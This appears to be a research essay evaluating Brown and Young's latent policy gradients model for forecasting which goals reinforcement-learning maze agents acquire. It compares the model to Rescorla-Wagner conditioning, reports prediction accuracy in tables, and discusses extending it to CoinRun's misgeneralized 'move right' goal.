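Psychologists have known about this effect in animals for decades. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, describes the standard experiment. An animal first learns that cue A, such as a light, predicts food, and then receives food after A and a second cue, B, are presented together. When tested, it responds less to B alone than an animal that skipped the first phase.

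The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 explains this with one equation. On each trial, the weight of a cue changes by

α × x × (r − v)

where α is a learning rate, x is the intensity of the cue, r is the reward, and v is the reward predicted by all the cues present, added together. If A already predicts the food, r − v is zero and there is nothing left for B to learn.

Brown and Young took inspiration from this model, and the equations closely resemble each other. In theirs, the factor 1 − τv acts like the prediction error, since it shrinks to zero as the goal's value approaches 1/τ. The older model also multiplies each update by separate salience terms, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains, and the diagonal of S has a similar role. But S adds effects of one feature on another, and the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) slows learning when the agent almost always or almost never reaches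 the goal.

Blocking is evidence about how agents acquire goals, because only some learning rules produce it. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares two rules mathematically. A Hebbian rule strengthens the link between a cue and an outcome each time they occur together, so B gains exactly as much whether or not A came first, but under a rule that corrects errors, A blocks B. The maze agents' behaviour therefore counts against the idea that reward simply strengthens whatever is in view when it arrives.

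The parallel also suggests testing for overexpectation, an effect Gershman describes. An animal first learns separately that each of two cues predicts a reward, then receives the usual reward after both cues appear together. Together the cues predict more reward than the animal receives, so each cue's association with the reward weakens even though a reward follows.

Brown and Young's model makes the same prediction for agents. After training on a red diamond and then on a black cross, the modelled agent gives a red cross a value of 2.24, although no red cross has appeared in training. A third stage that rewards it for reaching red crosses would lower this value to 1.43 and its chance of reaching one from 90 to 81 per cent. This seems implausible, because PPO would be making the agent worse at the only thing the third stage rewards. If real agents didn't get worse, the entropy term would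 probably be the cause of the wrong prediction. The experiments stopped at two stages, so they don't test this.

Latent policy gradients may also share some known failures of the Rescorla-Wagner model. In backward blocking, an animal first learns that A and B together predict a reward, and then that A alone does. Its response to B falls, which the Rescorla-Wagner model doesn't predict because B was absent from the second phase. Latent policy gradients can change the value of an absent feature, but only through entries in S that are the same for every agent. The method therefore cannot record that a particular agent learned two features together and should now value one less as it values the other more.

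### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young scored the model by its average KL divergence from the observed choices, where lower is better. For the first column of results below, in each of four rounds, they fitted the model to three-quarters of the training pipelines (their term for full training histories) and predicted the rest. For the other two columns, they fitted it to the simpler pipelines and predicted the more complex ones.

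| Model | Held-out pipelines | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds interactions between features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
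| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would have a loss above zero. When the researchers gave every agent its own score for each object, using 7,152 numbers fitted directly to the choices, the loss was 0.092. Requiring each object's score to be the sum of a colour score and a shape score raised the loss to 0.125. Both figures come from fits to the full data, where latent policy gradients had a loss of 0.151, so the model closes most of the gap between uniform guessing and the lowest loss any such scores could achieve.

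The floor of 0.092 also weakens the claim that preferences are coherent. With 100 episodes for each pair, chance would account for only about 0.01 of it. The rest must come from choices that no fixed set of scores can describe. For example, an agent might more often fail to reach either object when it likes both.

The model was much better at ranking objects than at predicting exact probabilities. In 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties, it correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often. Its predicted probabilities had an average total variation distance of 0.20, meaning that the largest error for any outcome or combination of outcomes in a pair averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 37 for uniform guessing.

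Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered the model's directional accuracy to 79.0 per cent. This is probably because it changes which pairs are excluded as near-ties, since it doesn't change the order of the two objects in any pair. If an agent reaches one object three times in 100 episodes and the other once, the difference is only 2 percentage points, but among the four successful episodes it is 50. Such pairs now count towards the accuracy figure, even though chance in a few episodes determines which object ranks higher.

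Both percentages come from the model fitted to all the data, including the agents it was predicting. A coin toss would score 50 per cent. The version that uses only the last stage scored 77.3 and 71.7 per cent, so knowing only an agent's latest goal would be enough to predict fairly well.

The test on two-stage agents is the most informative. The full model, the order-blind version and the version that uses only the last stage are identical for one-stage agents, so fitting them to those agents should give the same S. Any difference between them on two-stage agents has to come from how they treat the first stage. Including the first goal reduced the loss from 0.264 to 0.202, and simulating the stages in the right order reduced it to 0.185.

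Order therefore helps, but much less than the cases of blocking might suggest. On held-out pipelines, the order-blind version was only 0.002 worse, less than the standard error of about 0.003. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order. Order should matter mainly when two goals share exactly one feature, but many pipelines have only one stage or two goals that share no features.

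The distractor test bears on how contrary evidence works. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. If we ignore the effects of one feature on another, training raises the weight for crosses in proportion to the probability that the agent misses the goal. It raises the weight for red in proportion only to the probability that the agent reaches neither object, because red can draw the agent toward an object but can't help it choose between the two. Training also lowers the weight for rings. A model fitted on data without distractors predicted agents trained with them at a loss of 0.154, so this arithmetic seems roughly right for real agents.

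### What kind of forecast this is

A forecaster can fit the matrix S only after training a set of agents with the same network on the same task and observing their choices. The fitted model can then predict the preferences of agents with new training histories. None of the other accounts has done as much to predict a wrong goal, but these predictions are limited to new agents with the same network and task.

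In the cross-validation, the held-out pipelines closely resemble ones used for fitting. If the pipeline from a blue ring to a red plus is in the held-out quarter, the fitting set probably includes the pipeline from a blue ring to a black plus, or from a black ring to a red plus. Predicting two-stage agents is a larger step, because the numbers were fitted only to one-stage agents.

The results may still have influenced the model's design. Brown and Young present the model as an explanation of persistence and blocking, two effects of two-stage training that they had already observed. They don't report having published predictions before training the second-stage agents. Their test is therefore stronger than a postdiction but weaker than a prediction recorded in advance. Since the code, data and matrix are public, anyone could now record predictions for three-stage agents before training them.

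Brown and Young gave each of the 298 agents a different training history and trained each from a single seed. They argue that the many symmetrical pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for the matrix, because every entry draws on many agents, but it doesn't show how predictable a single agent is. In the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the seed alone could change an agent's preference. If the same happens here, part of the 0.153 is random variation that no model based on training history could remove, and a better model could reduce only the rest. Training nine more seeds for each of the 12 one-stage pipelines would separate the two parts. This would take 108 runs, each shorter than a two-stage run.

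The researchers also knew the candidate features in advance, which forecasters rarely do. They built the objects from colours and shapes and placed them at random, so nothing else in the maze correlated with the reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the difficulty was thinking of moving right as a possible goal.

### What CoinRun would require

No entry in φ represents a place or a direction, so latent policy gradients could not have predicted the proxy in CoinRun or the corner maze. Given objects called "coin" and "end wall", the model would have divided the value between them, but the actor learned to pursue neither.

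Adding an entry for "right" would not be enough, because the model predicts choices between objects that an agent can reach, and "right" is a direction. The formula for choices would have to cover actions or routes instead. The critic would also need its own set of weights, because it learned a different proxy.

The larger problem is how to set the new entries in S. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin, the wall and the movement to the right always went together. If we start the weights at zero and ignore effects between features, the model divides the goal's value among such features in proportion to the squares of their diagonal entries in S. The forecast would therefore depend entirely on those entries, and fitting them to agents that had already run past the coin would use the behavior the model is supposed to predict.

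A forecaster could estimate them from other versions of the game. Some agents could train with the coin in the middle of a level, others on levels that run from right to left, and others with walls in unusual places. The matrix fitted to these agents would then need to predict what happens in the original levels, just as the matrix fitted to the one-stage agents predicted the results for the two-stage ones. This test would show whether the method works for places and directions, though forecasting one training run would take many others.

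Measuring salience in untrained networks might avoid that expense. The published diagonal of SSᵀ gives ten numbers to aim for:

| Feature | Strength in the fitted model |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Circle | 2.77 |
| Green | 2.75 |
| Black | 1.59 |
| Hollow diamond | 1.45 |

A researcher could build Brown and Young's network with random weights, show it images from their mazes and measure how easily a decoder identifies each feature. Green, the circle and the hollow diamond were never goals, so their strengths are less certain than those of the other seven features. If ranking those seven by ease of decoding gave the same order as the table, researchers might be able to estimate S without trained agents.
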